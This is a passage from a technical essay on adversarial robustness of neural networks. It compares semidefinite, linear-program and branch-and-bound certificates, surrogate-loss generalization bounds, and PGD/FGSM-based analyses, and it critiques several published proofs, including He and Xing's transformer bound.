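The network's true robust error on these images is at most 20%, so the original 35% certificate overestimated it by at least 15 percentage points. The surrogate of Yin and colleagues must be looser still, because it uses a single penalty for all classes.

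The table also limits how well the tree transform can do, because the linear program adds constraints to the same intervals and so certifies every image the tree transform does. The tree transform therefore fails on at least 97% of the images for the first network and on all of them for the adversarially trained one. The semidefinite certificate is clearly the tighter of the two founding methods on the first network. The order may well reverse on the second network, but this is uncertain because the linear program's 22% certified error is only a lower limit on the tree transform's.

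How often hidden units switch explains much of the linear program's behaviour. For a typical image, 20% of the hidden units switch in the network trained for the linear program's certificate, and 75% switch in the network trained for the semidefinite certificate.

Some of the remaining gap between 9% and 18% may be real vulnerability that PGD missed. After the attack, the average margin was 1.2 on images the new program could not certify and 4.5 on images it could, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified ones. The new program also needed the interval limits on the hidden layers, without which it failed to certify more than 90% of images. Its main drawback was that it took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program.

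### When is the semidefinite relaxation exact?

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that this kind of relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions. The theorem concerns a modified attack. Given an input x̂ and a target ẑ, the adversary looks for the smallest Euclidean change to x̂ that brings the hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of ẑ. (Here ρ is a radius, not the ReLU.) The relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of that change, and the bound is exact in either of these cases:

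- The output at x̂ is already within ρ of the target, so the answer is zero.
- ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)), and no entry of Wx̂ − ẑ is as large as ẑ_min²/(2ρκ) in absolute value.

Here ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞ measures how close the rows of W are to being linearly dependent. The second case requires WWᵀ to be invertible, which excludes any layer with more units than inputs. It also excludes the two units that make up |x₁ − x₂|, since their weight vectors are negatives of each other.

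The ordinary attack, which only needs to change the predicted class, is the limit of this problem as ρ goes to infinity. Exactness at a finite ρ doesn't carry over to that limit, and Zhang notes that the relaxation of the ordinary problem is often loose in practice. The pair of hidden units above shows that having only one hidden layer doesn't guarantee an exact margin.

The relaxation can be loose even for a single neuron. Let x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1. With ρ = 0.4, the adversary has to move the input to 0.6, a distance of 1.6, and the relaxation gives exactly that distance. With ρ = 0.75, the true distance is 1.25, but the relaxation gives only 1.15. By Zhang's theorem, the relaxation is loose for this target when ρ is from 0.5 up to 1.

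Zhang's explanation for deeper networks is geometric. The relaxation replaces numbers with vectors, and it is exact when the optimal vectors all lie along one line, because they then behave like ordinary numbers. With one layer, the neuron's output vector must lie in a ball centred on that line, so the shortest vector in the ball also lies on the line. A second layer replaces the ball with a region bounded by a hyperboloid. The sides of this region contain vectors that are only slightly longer but point away from the line, and these can reach the target with a smaller change to the input.

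A redundant layer is enough to cause this. Applying a ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once, so the true distance at ρ = 0.4 is still 1.6, but the relaxation for the two-layer version gives 1.43. In Zhang's experiments with a convolutional network on MNIST, the relaxation of the modified attack was exact in every case for the first layer alone and in no case for two or more layers. Zhang's program leaves out the interval limits that Raghunathan and colleagues impose on hidden layers, so these results don't show how loose the version with those limits is.

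### The verifiers of 2025 and 2026

The leading verifiers combine fast linear bounds with a search over cases, known as branch and bound. For the pair ρ(x₁ + x₂) + ρ(x₁ − x₂), the search can split the ball into four cases according to which units are active. The function is linear in each case, and the largest of the four maxima is 2ε, the true value. In general, the number of cases doubles with every unit that might switch, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully and stop as soon as its bounds are good enough.

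α,β-CROWN works this way. It finished first of thirteen tools in the 2026 verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent, includes the conditions of each case in the bound calculation, and adds further linear constraints called cutting planes. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming, which can solve the problem exactly.

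A tool's rank in this competition is weak evidence about slack, because the score counts solved problems and the organizers of several benchmarks removed the easy ones. For the vision-transformer benchmark, for example, the α,β-CROWN team excluded images on which PGD succeeded and images that a basic linear method could certify. That benchmark used an attack size of 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and networks with only two or three layers.

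Chiu and colleagues measured the gap between certified and attacked accuracy on 200 test images per network, but for attacks bounded in Euclidean norm rather than ℓ∞ norm. Their verifier, SDP-CROWN, takes the linear bounds of α-CROWN, the bound-propagation part of the same tool, and tightens their constant term with a semidefinite argument that adds only one parameter per layer. The table shows accuracy, so certified values closer to the PGD column are better.

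| Network | Accuracy under PGD | SDP-CROWN | Best branch-and-bound method | Single Lipschitz constant | Full semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% | 41% | 29% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional (CNN-A) | 55.5% | 49% | 20% | 39% | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional (ConvLarge) | 72.5% | 63.5% | 6% | 47.5% | too slow |

On the MNIST network, the full semidefinite program came within one point of the attack, so the program and the attack are both nearly exact there. The program took about 18 minutes per image, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. On the large network, which has about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and left a gap of 9 points.

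Branch and bound does poorly partly because the attack is Euclidean. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the Euclidean ball in a box before it relaxes the neurons, and for a CIFAR-10 image the corners of that box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Under an ℓ∞ attack the allowed set is already a box, so this source of slack disappears.

The Lipschitz column comes from multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. Like the surrogate of Yin and colleagues, this method bounds the effect of an attack with numbers that depend only on the weights, yet it certified far more images than branch and bound did on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Chiu and colleagues had trained all of these networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which favours such a method.

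## What does a surrogate bound say about the gap seen in adversarial training?

Both surrogates lead to the guarantee from the end of the first section. With high probability, the population robust risk of every network in the class is at most its population surrogate risk, which is at most its empirical surrogate risk plus a complexity term and a confidence term. The bound covers every attack that stays within the ball, known or not, and holds whether the network comes from ordinary training, adversarial training or training on the surrogate.

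Yin and colleagues motivated their work with the drop in accuracy under attack from training images to test images. The guarantee limits how low the test accuracy can be, but it does not explain why it is lower than the training accuracy.

### The slack stays in the gap

Subtracting the empirical robust risk from both ends of the guarantee gives

R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ≤ [ R̂ₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ] + 2ℜ(ℓ̂_F) + 3·√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

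The left side is now the robust generalization gap, and the bracket is the average slack on the training set. With fixed limits on the weights, the last two terms shrink as n grows, but the slack may not. For a fixed network, the training average converges to the average slack over the distribution, which depends on the network and the surrogate but not on the sample.

An exact identity shows what is missing:

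robust gap = surrogate gap + (average training slack − average population slack).

The uniform bound controls the surrogate gap but not the difference between the two slacks. Adversarial training can make that difference large because it lowers the robust loss on the training examples, and the training slack grows if the surrogate loss on those examples does not fall as much.

A family of simple networks illustrates this. The input is a single number, and the data are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely and all with the same correct label. Let ε = 0.3 and γ = 1. Every network has a margin of 1 at every whole number. Just to the right of each whole number k, the margin either stays at 1 or dips, falling steadily to 0.5 at k + 0.3 and returning to 1 at k + 0.6. (Three ReLU units with constants in their inputs can produce a dip.) The robust loss at k is 0 if the margin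 stays flat and 0.5 if it dips, because the adversary can move the input by 0.3, just far enough to reach the bottom of the dip.

The steepest slope in any of these networks is 5/3, so no attack can lower a margin by more than 0.3 × 5/3 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the clean margin therefore gives a valid surrogate. Like the semidefinite surrogate, this surrogate applies the same penalty to every input. Its loss is 0.5 for every network at every whole number.

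Suppose we draw 1,000 training examples, and training produces a network that is flat at the training numbers and has a dip at every other number.

| | Training set | Population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust risk | 0 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
| Surrogate risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average slack | 0.5 | 0.0005 | −0.4995 |

The surrogate bounds the population robust risk by 0.5, just above the true value of 0.4995. The bound needs no complexity or confidence term because the surrogate loss is constant. But the robust risk on the training set is 0, and the surrogate risk doesn't reflect this gap. The adversarial training objective doesn't favor a network without dips over this one, because both have zero robust training loss.

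### The criticism from Xiao and colleagues

Xiao and colleagues object that the empirical term in the surrogate bounds is not what practical adversarial training minimizes, and that the bounds do not directly describe the gap between training and test performance. *Bridging the Gap* classifies earlier results by whether they cover deep networks, treat the robust loss itself, and match the best bounds for unattacked data. It places both surrogates among the results that do not treat the robust loss itself, and concludes that these results cannot bound the robust gap.

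The objection about the gap is largely correct, and it affects some of the conclusions in the founding papers. Khim and Loh write that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization error, because in their bounds an attack adds only a term of order ε/√n to the complexity. This is justified for two-class linear classifiers, where the transform is exact, so the slack is zero and the bound on the surrogate gap also bounds the robust gap. For deeper networks, the small extra term concerns the transformed network, whose gap can be much smaller than the original's. Similarly, Yin and colleagues' suggestion that ℓ1 limits might improve robust generalization does not follow from their surrogate theorem. The theorem shows that such limits keep the surrogate's complexity small, but in the family above that complexity is already zero and the robust gap is still about 0.5.

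"Cannot bound the gap" is slightly too strong, however. The inequality with the slack term is a bound on the gap, and it is possible to compute an upper limit on the slack. An attack never finds more than the robust loss, so

R̂ₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ≤ R̂ₙ(f) − (average training loss under PGD).

The MNIST results in the previous section suggest how large this limit can be, although they come from test images. The linear program's certified error exceeded the error under PGD by 4 percentage points for the network trained on that certificate, and by 91 points for the adversarially trained network. Such a gap bound could be useful for the first network but is useless for the second, which is the kind the criticism is about.

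The objection about the empirical term is also weaker for networks trained on the surrogate, because that term is then the training objective, apart from any changes made to ease optimization. Khim and Loh propose optimizing their risk bounds directly but give algorithms only for linear classifiers.

Even for ordinary adversarial training, the objection is weaker than it seems. PGD training minimizes the loss at the points that PGD finds, which isn't the empirical robust risk either. A bound on the gap is also less useful when the exact empirical robust risk is unknown. Suppose a theorem showed that the gap is at most 20 percentage points, and PGD found an error of 5% on the training set. The population robust error could still exceed 25%, because PGD may have missed some of the training error. If the true robust error on the training set is 15%, the theorem allows a population error of 35%.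 A surrogate errs in the opposite direction, because it can only overstate the training term.

The two approaches can also work together. Since the surrogate risk is never below the robust risk on the training set, the uniform bound for the exact loss gives

R̃(f) ≤ R̂ₙ(f) + 2ℜ(ℓ̃_F) + 3·√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

This combined bound uses the complexity of the exact robust losses and uses the surrogate only on the training set, so any valid certificate will do, including a branch-and-bound verifier whose complexity nobody has studied. It isn't always better than the bound from the surrogate alone. In the family with dips, the complexity of the robust losses is 0.25 if all the training numbers are distinct, so the combined bound is at least 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, while the surrogate alone gives 0.5.

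### A larger loss can have a smaller complexity

The family also shows that surrogate losses can have lower complexity than robust losses, even when the surrogate loss is never below the robust loss. Its surrogate losses have complexity 0, and its robust losses have complexity 0.25. We therefore can't conclude that the surrogate's complexity bounds the robust gap just because the surrogate loss bounds the robust loss.

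The simplest counterexample does not involve networks. Every function with values between 0 and 1 is bounded above by the constant function 1. The class containing only this constant has complexity zero, like any class with a single member. The class of all functions with values between 0 and 1 can realize every pattern of losses on distinct inputs, so its complexity is 1/2.

The shortcut fails because about half of the examples in the Rademacher complexity have a negative sign, and raising the loss at those examples lowers the sum. A risk is an average with positive weights, so raising the loss at an example can only raise the risk. The complexity depends on how much the losses vary from one network to another, so a surrogate that gives every network the same high loss has a complexity of zero. Some definitions put an absolute value around the sum. The constant 1 then has a complexity of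 about 0.025 with 1,000 examples, still far below 1/2.

Xiao and colleagues say that the complexity of the tree-transformed networks approximates that of the exact robust losses. The inequality between the two losses doesn't justify this claim, since it doesn't even determine which complexity is larger.

Rademacher complexity is monotone in a different sense. If one class of functions contains another, its complexity is at least as high, because for every pattern of signs the supremum is over more functions. Xiao and colleagues use this correctly to prove a lower bound for deep networks. They show that a class of deep networks with a suitable activation function contains a class of linear classifiers.

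Khim and Loh, and Yin and colleagues, avoid the domination mistake in their founding papers. Both groups compare the losses of one network at a time, which is enough to compare its risks, and then bound the complexity of the surrogate losses alone.

### Bounding the exact complexity

A direct bound on the robust gap must account for each network having its own worst-case inputs. Xiao and colleagues do this with a lemma. For any two networks and any training example, the perturbation ball around the example contains a point where the networks' ordinary losses differ by at least as much as their robust losses do. They call this point an intermediate adversarial example.

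At the worst-case input for the network with the larger robust loss, that network's ordinary loss equals its robust loss, while the other network's ordinary loss is at most its own robust loss. The difference between the ordinary losses at that input is therefore at least the difference between the robust losses.

For example, if two networks have linear margins 2x and −x, and the input x = 0 can be perturbed by up to ε = 0.1, the first margin falls to −0.2 at x = −0.1 and the second falls to −0.1 at x = 0.1. These smallest margins differ by 0.1. At x = −0.1, the first network's worst input, the two margins are −0.2 and 0.1, which differ by 0.3.

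This makes it possible to approximate the whole class of robust losses with a finite set of networks. If two networks have nearly the same weights, their ordinary losses are close at every point in the ball, so by the lemma their robust losses are close too. Any finite set of weight settings that comes near every allowed setting therefore also comes near every robust loss. Counting the settings in such a set gives a bound on ℜ(ℓ̃_F) that, for Euclidean attacks and a loss of slope at most 1, is proportional to

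(B + ε) · (product of the layers' Frobenius norms) · √(number of weights · log(number of layers)) / √n.

Here B is the largest Euclidean length of a training input. The formula contains no slack, so it bounds the gap itself.

The number of weights appears because the argument approximates the weight matrices rather than their outputs on particular inputs. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues go back to approximating outputs, but require each layer's approximation to work at every point in the perturbation set at once. They call the number of approximations needed a uniform covering number. Since the approximation works everywhere in the set, it doesn't matter which point a particular pair of networks selects. This gives the exact-loss bound described in the third section, which has the same form as the 2017 bound for clean data.

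### A transformer bound that uses the shortcut

*Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026) studies a single-layer transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains t inputs with their correct outputs, all generated by the same linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the transformer must predict. The paper concerns trainable positional encodings, learned numbers added to the internal representation of each example to mark its place in the prompt. An adversary may change the inputs in the prompt by a total Euclidean distance of at most ε, and the loss is the squared error.

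The surrogate in the paper is valid, because if a change in the prompt can change the prediction f(X) by at most L times the size of the change, the robust loss is at most (|f(X) − y| + Lε)². But He and Xing mistakenly infer from this inequality, "by the monotonicity of the Rademacher complexity", that the robust losses have no higher complexity than the surrogate losses. They then bound the complexity of the surrogate losses by a constant times that of the predictions.

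A one-parameter model shows that the conclusion can be false. Let f(x) = θx with θ between −1 and 1, and let every training input and label be 0. Every prediction on the sample is then 0, and the surrogate loss is ε² for every θ, so both have zero complexity. But the robust loss θ²ε² varies with θ, and its complexity is about 0.04ε² with 100 examples.

The rest of the proof contains three things that might repair this step.

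The first is the contraction inequality, which He and Xing use to pass from the surrogate losses to the predictions. It applies to the surrogate loss because that loss depends on the network only through its prediction at the training prompt. The robust loss also depends on predictions at nearby prompts, so the inequality does not apply to it. In the model above, every θ gives the same prediction at 0, but the robust loss varies with θ.

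The paper also evaluates the complexity on attacked prompts instead of clean ones, but this doesn't help either. A single fixed set of attacked prompts will not generally include the worst prompts for every network. If each network gets its own worst prompts, the networks no longer share a common sample, and the standard bounds for the predictions don't apply.

The third is more promising. To bound the complexity of the predictions, He and Xing approximate the set of parameters by a finite set, assuming that nearby parameters give nearby predictions on the sample. If this assumption also held for every prompt the adversary can produce, the lemma about intermediate adversarial examples would extend the approximation to the robust losses. Extending the assumption seems feasible for bounded weights and prompts, since an attack can increase a prompt's norm by at most ε. He and Xing build on the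 work of Xiao and colleagues but use a surrogate because, they write, that work's core tools are designed for classification. The lemma, however, needs only a continuous loss and a closed, bounded set of perturbations, so it also covers squared error.

He and Xing first remove two sets of weights by contraction, but this step is invalid inside the maximum over prompts, so the repaired proof would need to approximate those weights too. In their simulations, with five-dimensional inputs and an internal dimension of 1,024, including them would raise the number of parameters from about 1.05 million to 2.1 million. The bound grows with the square root of this number, so it would increase by a factor of about 1.4, apart from changes in the other constants.

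Even then, the argument would not prove the printed theorem. In the theorem, the complexity falls roughly as 1/√t as the prompt gets longer, because the paper takes the diameter of the set of allowed parameters to shrink at that rate. But the paper defines this set so that some of the attention weights can move anywhere within a fixed distance of a reference point, whatever the value of t, so the diameter cannot shrink to zero. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that parameters are close whenever they produce similar linear predictors. With five-dimensional inputs, a linear predictor has only five coefficients, which cannot determine a million parameters. This problem also affects the bound for unattacked prompts.

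The one conclusion that still holds is that trainable positional encodings don't lower the complexity of the robust losses, if the other weights have the same limits. Setting all the positional numbers to zero gives the transformer without positional encoding, so the class with trainable encodings contains the class without them, and the valid form of monotonicity applies. This doesn't show how much higher the complexity is with the encodings, or that an attack widens the difference. He and Xing infer the widening by comparing two upper bounds, which would not establish it even if both were correct.

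They also measured the gap in simulations, training on 309 regression problems, testing on 9,991 others, and averaging over six runs. With 30 examples in the prompt and no attack, the gap in squared error was 0.81 with trainable positional encodings, 0.68 without positional encodings, and 0.66 with rotary encoding, a fixed scheme. The gap was also larger with trainable encodings under a 40-step PGD attack, but the gap in the true robust loss could be larger or smaller than the one measured under PGD.

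## Can the risk under a particular training attack be bounded instead?

Researchers report the error of adversarially trained networks under some attack, usually PGD. A theorist can therefore fix the attack and study the loss at the point it returns, A(f, x), instead of the exact robust loss. This attack loss, ℓ(f(A(f, x)), y), contains no maximum over the ball, so the uniform bound from the first section applies directly and limits the gap between training and test performance under that attack. The bound leaves no slack, whereas the upper-bound surrogates leave the robust gap unbounded. The complexity term becomes the hard part to bound, because the attacked input changes whenever the weights do.

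### When a tiny change in the weights redirects the attack

The simplest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss at the clean input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. A Euclidean version takes a step of length ε along the gradient itself. For a linear classifier, one step reaches the worst point in the ball. When the function is curved and the gradient is small, the step can reach a loss far below the maximum in the ball.

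Take a single input t, an example at t = 0 and the margin

m(t) = 1 − ct + 30t³,

which a small network with smooth activations can follow closely. Let ε = 0.3 and γ = 1. If c = 0.001, the margin falls very slightly to the right, so the attack moves to t = 0.3. The margin there is 1.81 and the ramp loss is 0. If c = −0.001, the attack moves to t = −0.3 instead, where the margin is 0.19 and the loss is 0.81. The robust loss is about 0.81 in both cases. A change of 0.002 in one coefficient has moved the attack loss by 0.81 and the robust loss by 0.0006.

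To exclude such cases, the proofs assume that the gradient's length is at least some κ > 0. If the gradient changes by Δ, its unit vector then changes by at most 2Δ/κ, so the Euclidean one-step perturbation moves by at most 2εΔ/κ. The gradient must also vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out ReLU networks because the slope jumps when a unit switches on.

### Bounds from spectral norms

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) uses these assumptions to prove bounds for three attacks. Its method, PAC-Bayes, measures how much random noise a network's weights can tolerate. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, adding Gaussian noise to the weights changes no score by more than γ/4 at any allowed input. Then the population error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term that grows with the size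 of the weights relative to the noise.

Under attack, noise affects the scores in two ways. It changes the function, and it also moves the attacked input, which changes the scores by at most the length of that move times the product of the layers' spectral norms. Call this product Π, and let S = ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ + … + Π be the sum of the partial products. For L layers of h units and inputs of length at most B, the theorem for the Euclidean one-step attack bounds the population error under that attack by the share of attacked training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term of order

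√( (B + ε)² L² h log(Lh) · Φ / (γ²n) ),

leaving out a logarithmic term inside the root. Here

Φ = [ Π · (1 + (ε/κ)·Π·S) ]² · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖².

When ε = 0, this is the corresponding bound for unattacked data. The attack changes the bound mainly through the factor 1 + (ε/κ)ΠS, where ΠS bounds how fast the loss gradient can change.

Farnia and colleagues write that the adversarial part of the generalization error vanishes if the spectral norms are small enough. Holding κ fixed while the norms shrink would be a poor reading of the theorem, since no gradient can be longer than Π.

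The assumption therefore implies κ ≤ Π, and the attack factor is at least 1 + εS. For five layers of spectral norm 1 and the attack size used on CIFAR-10 (a Euclidean length of 2.44), the factor is at least 13.2.

The floor κ is a strong assumption. It must hold for every network in the class, every label and every point within ε of the data, yet the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths for a spectrally normalized AlexNet, an image network, and found them consistent with a floor, but the plot covers only that one network at its own training examples.

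Their second attack is the Euclidean form of PGD, with r steps of length α. The theorem replaces ε/κ with

(α/κ) · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(r−1)), where q = 2αΠS/κ.

The experiments used 15 steps of length 2ε/15. For the same five-layer network, q is at least 3.25 and the attack factor rises from 13.2 to about 35 million. Even this seems too small, because each step starts from the perturbation already made. An earlier shift therefore carries over in full before the new gradient adds to it, and the ratio of the series should be 1 + q. For a linear classifier, for example, all the steps go the same way, so a change in direction accumulates over them, but for small q the printed series includes little more than one step. With the larger ratio, the factor exceeds a billion.

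The third attack, Wasserstein risk minimization, penalizes the perturbation's size instead of confining it to a ball. The adversary maximizes the loss minus (λ/2) times the squared length of the perturbation. If λ is larger than the rate at which the loss gradient can change, this objective is concave and has a single maximum, and a small change in the weights moves that maximum only slightly. The attack then finds the exact optimum, and κ no longer appears in the formula. However, the result is limited to this penalized adversary, and a network whose loss gradient can change quickly needs a large λ, which makes the adversary weak.

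### What spectral normalization did in experiments

The bounds suggest limiting the spectral norms during training. Farnia and colleagues divided each weight matrix W by max(1, ‖W‖/β) and chose β using 500 held-out examples. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy measured under the attack used in training.

| Network and training attack | Train | Test | Train, normalized | Test, normalized |
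|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, one step (Euclidean) | 98% | 54% | 93% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, PGD (Euclidean) | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, PGD (ℓ∞) | 99% | 44% | 86% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, PGD (Euclidean) | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network, PGD (Euclidean) | 99% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Normalization did not lower the reported test accuracy in any of the 42 combinations of data, network and training method. It narrowed AlexNet's gap under Euclidean PGD from 49 points to 30, but the ResNet still fitted its training set perfectly and had a gap of 45 points.

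One comparison supports the theory's choice of norm. An earlier method normalized only the convolution kernel, which underestimates how much the whole convolution can stretch its input. With the limit set to 1.6, the two convolutional layers of AlexNet still had true spectral norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy under PGD was 55%. Normalizing the whole convolution gave 60%. Accuracy was 55% with weight decay, 54% with batch normalization, 52% with dropout and 48% with no regularization.

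Farnia and colleagues also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Adversarial training only slightly delayed the network's fit to those labels. Test accuracy on random labels can't beat chance, so a bound that depends only on the architecture has to allow for a very large gap between training and test accuracy. A tighter bound needs some limit on the weights.

### Low rank instead of shallow depth

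Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, studied FGSM under the ℓ∞ attack. They bounded the Rademacher complexity of the attacked networks in terms of the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices, without dependence on depth.

The key observation in Gao's *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models* is that such a network is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. If an early weight matrix has rank r, the later layers compute a function of only r numbers, and their spectral norms limit how steep that function can be. A bound that covers all functions of that steepness doesn't need to account for how many layers compute this one.

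Reducing the bound's dependence on depth makes it depend more on rank. For Lipschitz functions of r variables, with r above 2, a standard covering argument gives an error that falls only like n^(−1/r), so halving the error at r = 10 takes 1,024 times as many examples. Ordinary training also doesn't force weight matrices to have low rank.

The attack again adds the problem of the moving input, and Xiao and colleagues point out that Gao and Wang also rely on a lower bound κ on the gradient. For FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient, a lower bound on the gradient's length would not be enough. The gradients (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are nearly identical and both have length about 1, but FGSM turns them into (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε). A lower bound on the absolute value of every coordinate would prevent such jumps, but it would also make the attack almost trivial. A continuous gradient whose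 coordinates never reach zero keeps the same signs throughout any connected region of inputs, so FGSM would push every example with a given label in that region in the same direction.

Gao and Wang also proved that the complexity is larger with an attack than without one, and Gao added that weight normalization can limit the increase. In experiments on synthetic data, depth had no effect on the complexity when the weight matrices had low rank. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) later adapted the covering technique to networks that learn from pairs of similar and dissimilar examples.

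### Passing one attack and failing another

These theorems all compare the risk on the training set with the risk on new data under one specified attack. The attack loss is never larger than the robust loss, so a small attack risk, even on the whole population, does not bound the robust risk from above. It also does not bound the risk under a different attack.

Mądry and colleagues measured how far apart the two can be. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and with PGD, at ε = 8/255, and tested both versions:

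| Trained with | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network had a test error of 4.9% under FGSM, so its train–test gap under that attack was at most 4.9 points. But it misclassified essentially every test image under PGD, which even a perfectly tight bound on that gap would not have revealed.

It was also more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Training can produce this by bending the function so that a full-length step lands somewhere safe. Let the margin be

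m(t) = 1.5 − 10ρ(t + 0.1) + 20ρ(t − 0.1),

with an example at t = 0 and ε = 0.3. The clean margin is 0.5 and falls to the right, so the one-step attack jumps to t = 0.3, where the margin is 1.5. It has jumped over a dip at t = 0.1, where the margin is −0.5. PGD with steps of 0.05 walks into the dip and stays there. The attack loss is 0, the clean ramp loss is 0.5 and the robust loss is 1.

PGD approximates the worst case much better, so a bound on the gap under PGD would be more useful. It would still not be a guarantee about the worst case, and the earlier comparison with AutoAttack shows that the difference between PGD and the worst case can be several points.

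### Training that provably defeats its own attack

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Networks* that adversarial training reaches a low attack loss for very wide networks with smooth activations. Their theorem allows any attack that returns a point in the perturbation set, even if that point changes discontinuously with the weights, so it does not require a lower bound on the gradient's size.

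The proof treats training as a game played in rounds. In each round, the attack picks points using the current weights, and gradient descent updates the weights on those points. A wide network is nearly linear in its weights close to its random starting point, so by results from online learning, its average loss over the rounds is not much higher than that of any fixed nearby setting of the weights on the same points. This includes the nearby setting with the lowest robust training loss, whose loss on points picked against another network can't exceed its own robust loss. So at some step, the attack loss on the training set is at most the best nearby robust loss plus a small tolerance.

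The required width grows in proportion to the number of training examples and exponentially with depth. Gao and colleagues also showed that sufficiently wide networks have a nearby setting with low robust training loss, but the required width is in general exponential in the input dimension.

They use "surrogate loss" to mean the attack loss, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' usage, and their definition even includes the ordinary training loss, as the case of an attack that leaves the input unchanged. A low value shows that this attack fails on the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee a low robust loss or good performance on new data. Their paper gives a reason for concern about new data, which is that any class of networks that can robustly fit every set of n suitably separated examples has a VC dimension (another measure of flexibility) of at least order n·d, where d is the input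 dimension. Without an adversary, some architectures can fit n examples with a VC dimension of order n log n.

### Keeping the maximum

Bounds on the exact robust loss, such as the one Xiao and colleagues published in 2026, avoid the slack of the upper surrogates and do not depend on one attack. In the example with the cubic margin, the robust loss barely changed while the attack loss jumped. The lemma about intermediate adversarial examples shows that this stability is general, so the proof does not require a gradient floor or smooth activations. The drawback is a large complexity term, with values above 10⁹ for trained networks.

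## Are the bounds small enough to be informative?

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound with a complexity term of 10⁹ rules nothing out. To explain the robust gap, a bound would have to be close to it. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) reports robust gaps for VGG networks of 9.67 percentage points on MNIST, 51.41 on CIFAR-10 and 78.82 on CIFAR-100. The two founding theorems have explicit constants, so we can compare their bounds with these gaps.

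### The semidefinite bound on MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. The root-mean-square length of an image is about 9.4, so ‖X‖ is about 9.4 × √60,000, or 2,300. Set all four limits in the theorem of Yin and colleagues to 1 (s₁ = s₂ = b₁ = b₂ = 1), and allow at most 784 hidden units. The term C for the clean margins is then the product of three factors:

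- 60 · log n · log(2d_max) / n = 60 × 11.0 × 7.36 / 60,000 = 0.081
- s₁s₂ · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) ]^(3/2) = 2^(3/2) = 2.83
- ‖X‖ = 2,300

This gives about 525, which the theorem divides by γ. A large γ would help, but T(f) counts every training example whose margin is at most γ plus the penalty, and the weight limits keep margins small. The absolute hidden weights add up to at most 1 and no pixel exceeds 1, so the hidden values also add up to at most 1. The output weights of any two classes have lengths that add up to at most 1, so no margin can exceed 1. If γ is 1 or more, every example counts as a failure and T(f) = 1. If γ is smaller, the complexity term exceeds 525. (With the spectral limits alone, an image of typical length could have a margin of √2 × 9.4 = 13.3, and the term would still be about 40.)

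Changing the limits on the weights never brings the theorem's bound below 1 on MNIST. The hidden vector has length at most b₁, and the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length at most √2·s₂, so no margin exceeds √2·b₁s₂. But C is at least 186·b₁s₂. So if even one training image has a margin above γ, C/γ is larger than 186/√2, or about 131. This holds for every network the theorem covers, whatever its width and weights. A bound below 1 would require more than four billion training images of the same size and length.

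C can be tightened by using a smaller constant and by replacing the ℓ1 norm with row lengths, as mentioned in the third section. Even with both changes, the term is still above 8 for any γ that the margin of an image of typical length could exceed.

The bound is much larger for realistic weights than in the favourable case. For the randomly initialized network from that section, with 500 hidden units, b₁ is about 15,800 and C is about 4.8 million. The attack term is only about 180 at ε = 0.1, so nearly all of the excess comes from the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the attack.

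### The tree-transform bound on MNIST

The bound of Khim and Loh does better when the norms are small. Take a two-class task, such as telling even digits from odd ones, with two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, and set M, α_F and α_q to 1. The factor that depends on depth and sample size is

(√(2 × 2 × log 2) + 1) / √60,000 = 2.67 / 245 = 0.0109.

The corollary requires R to be at least the length of every image. R = 28 is always large enough, because an image with all 784 pixels at the maximum brightness of 1 has length √784 = 28. The complexity term is then 2 × 28.1 × 0.0109 = 0.61. But the proof uses only the sum of the squared lengths, so 9.4 can replace 28, which gives a term of 0.21, or 0.21/γ for the ramp loss.

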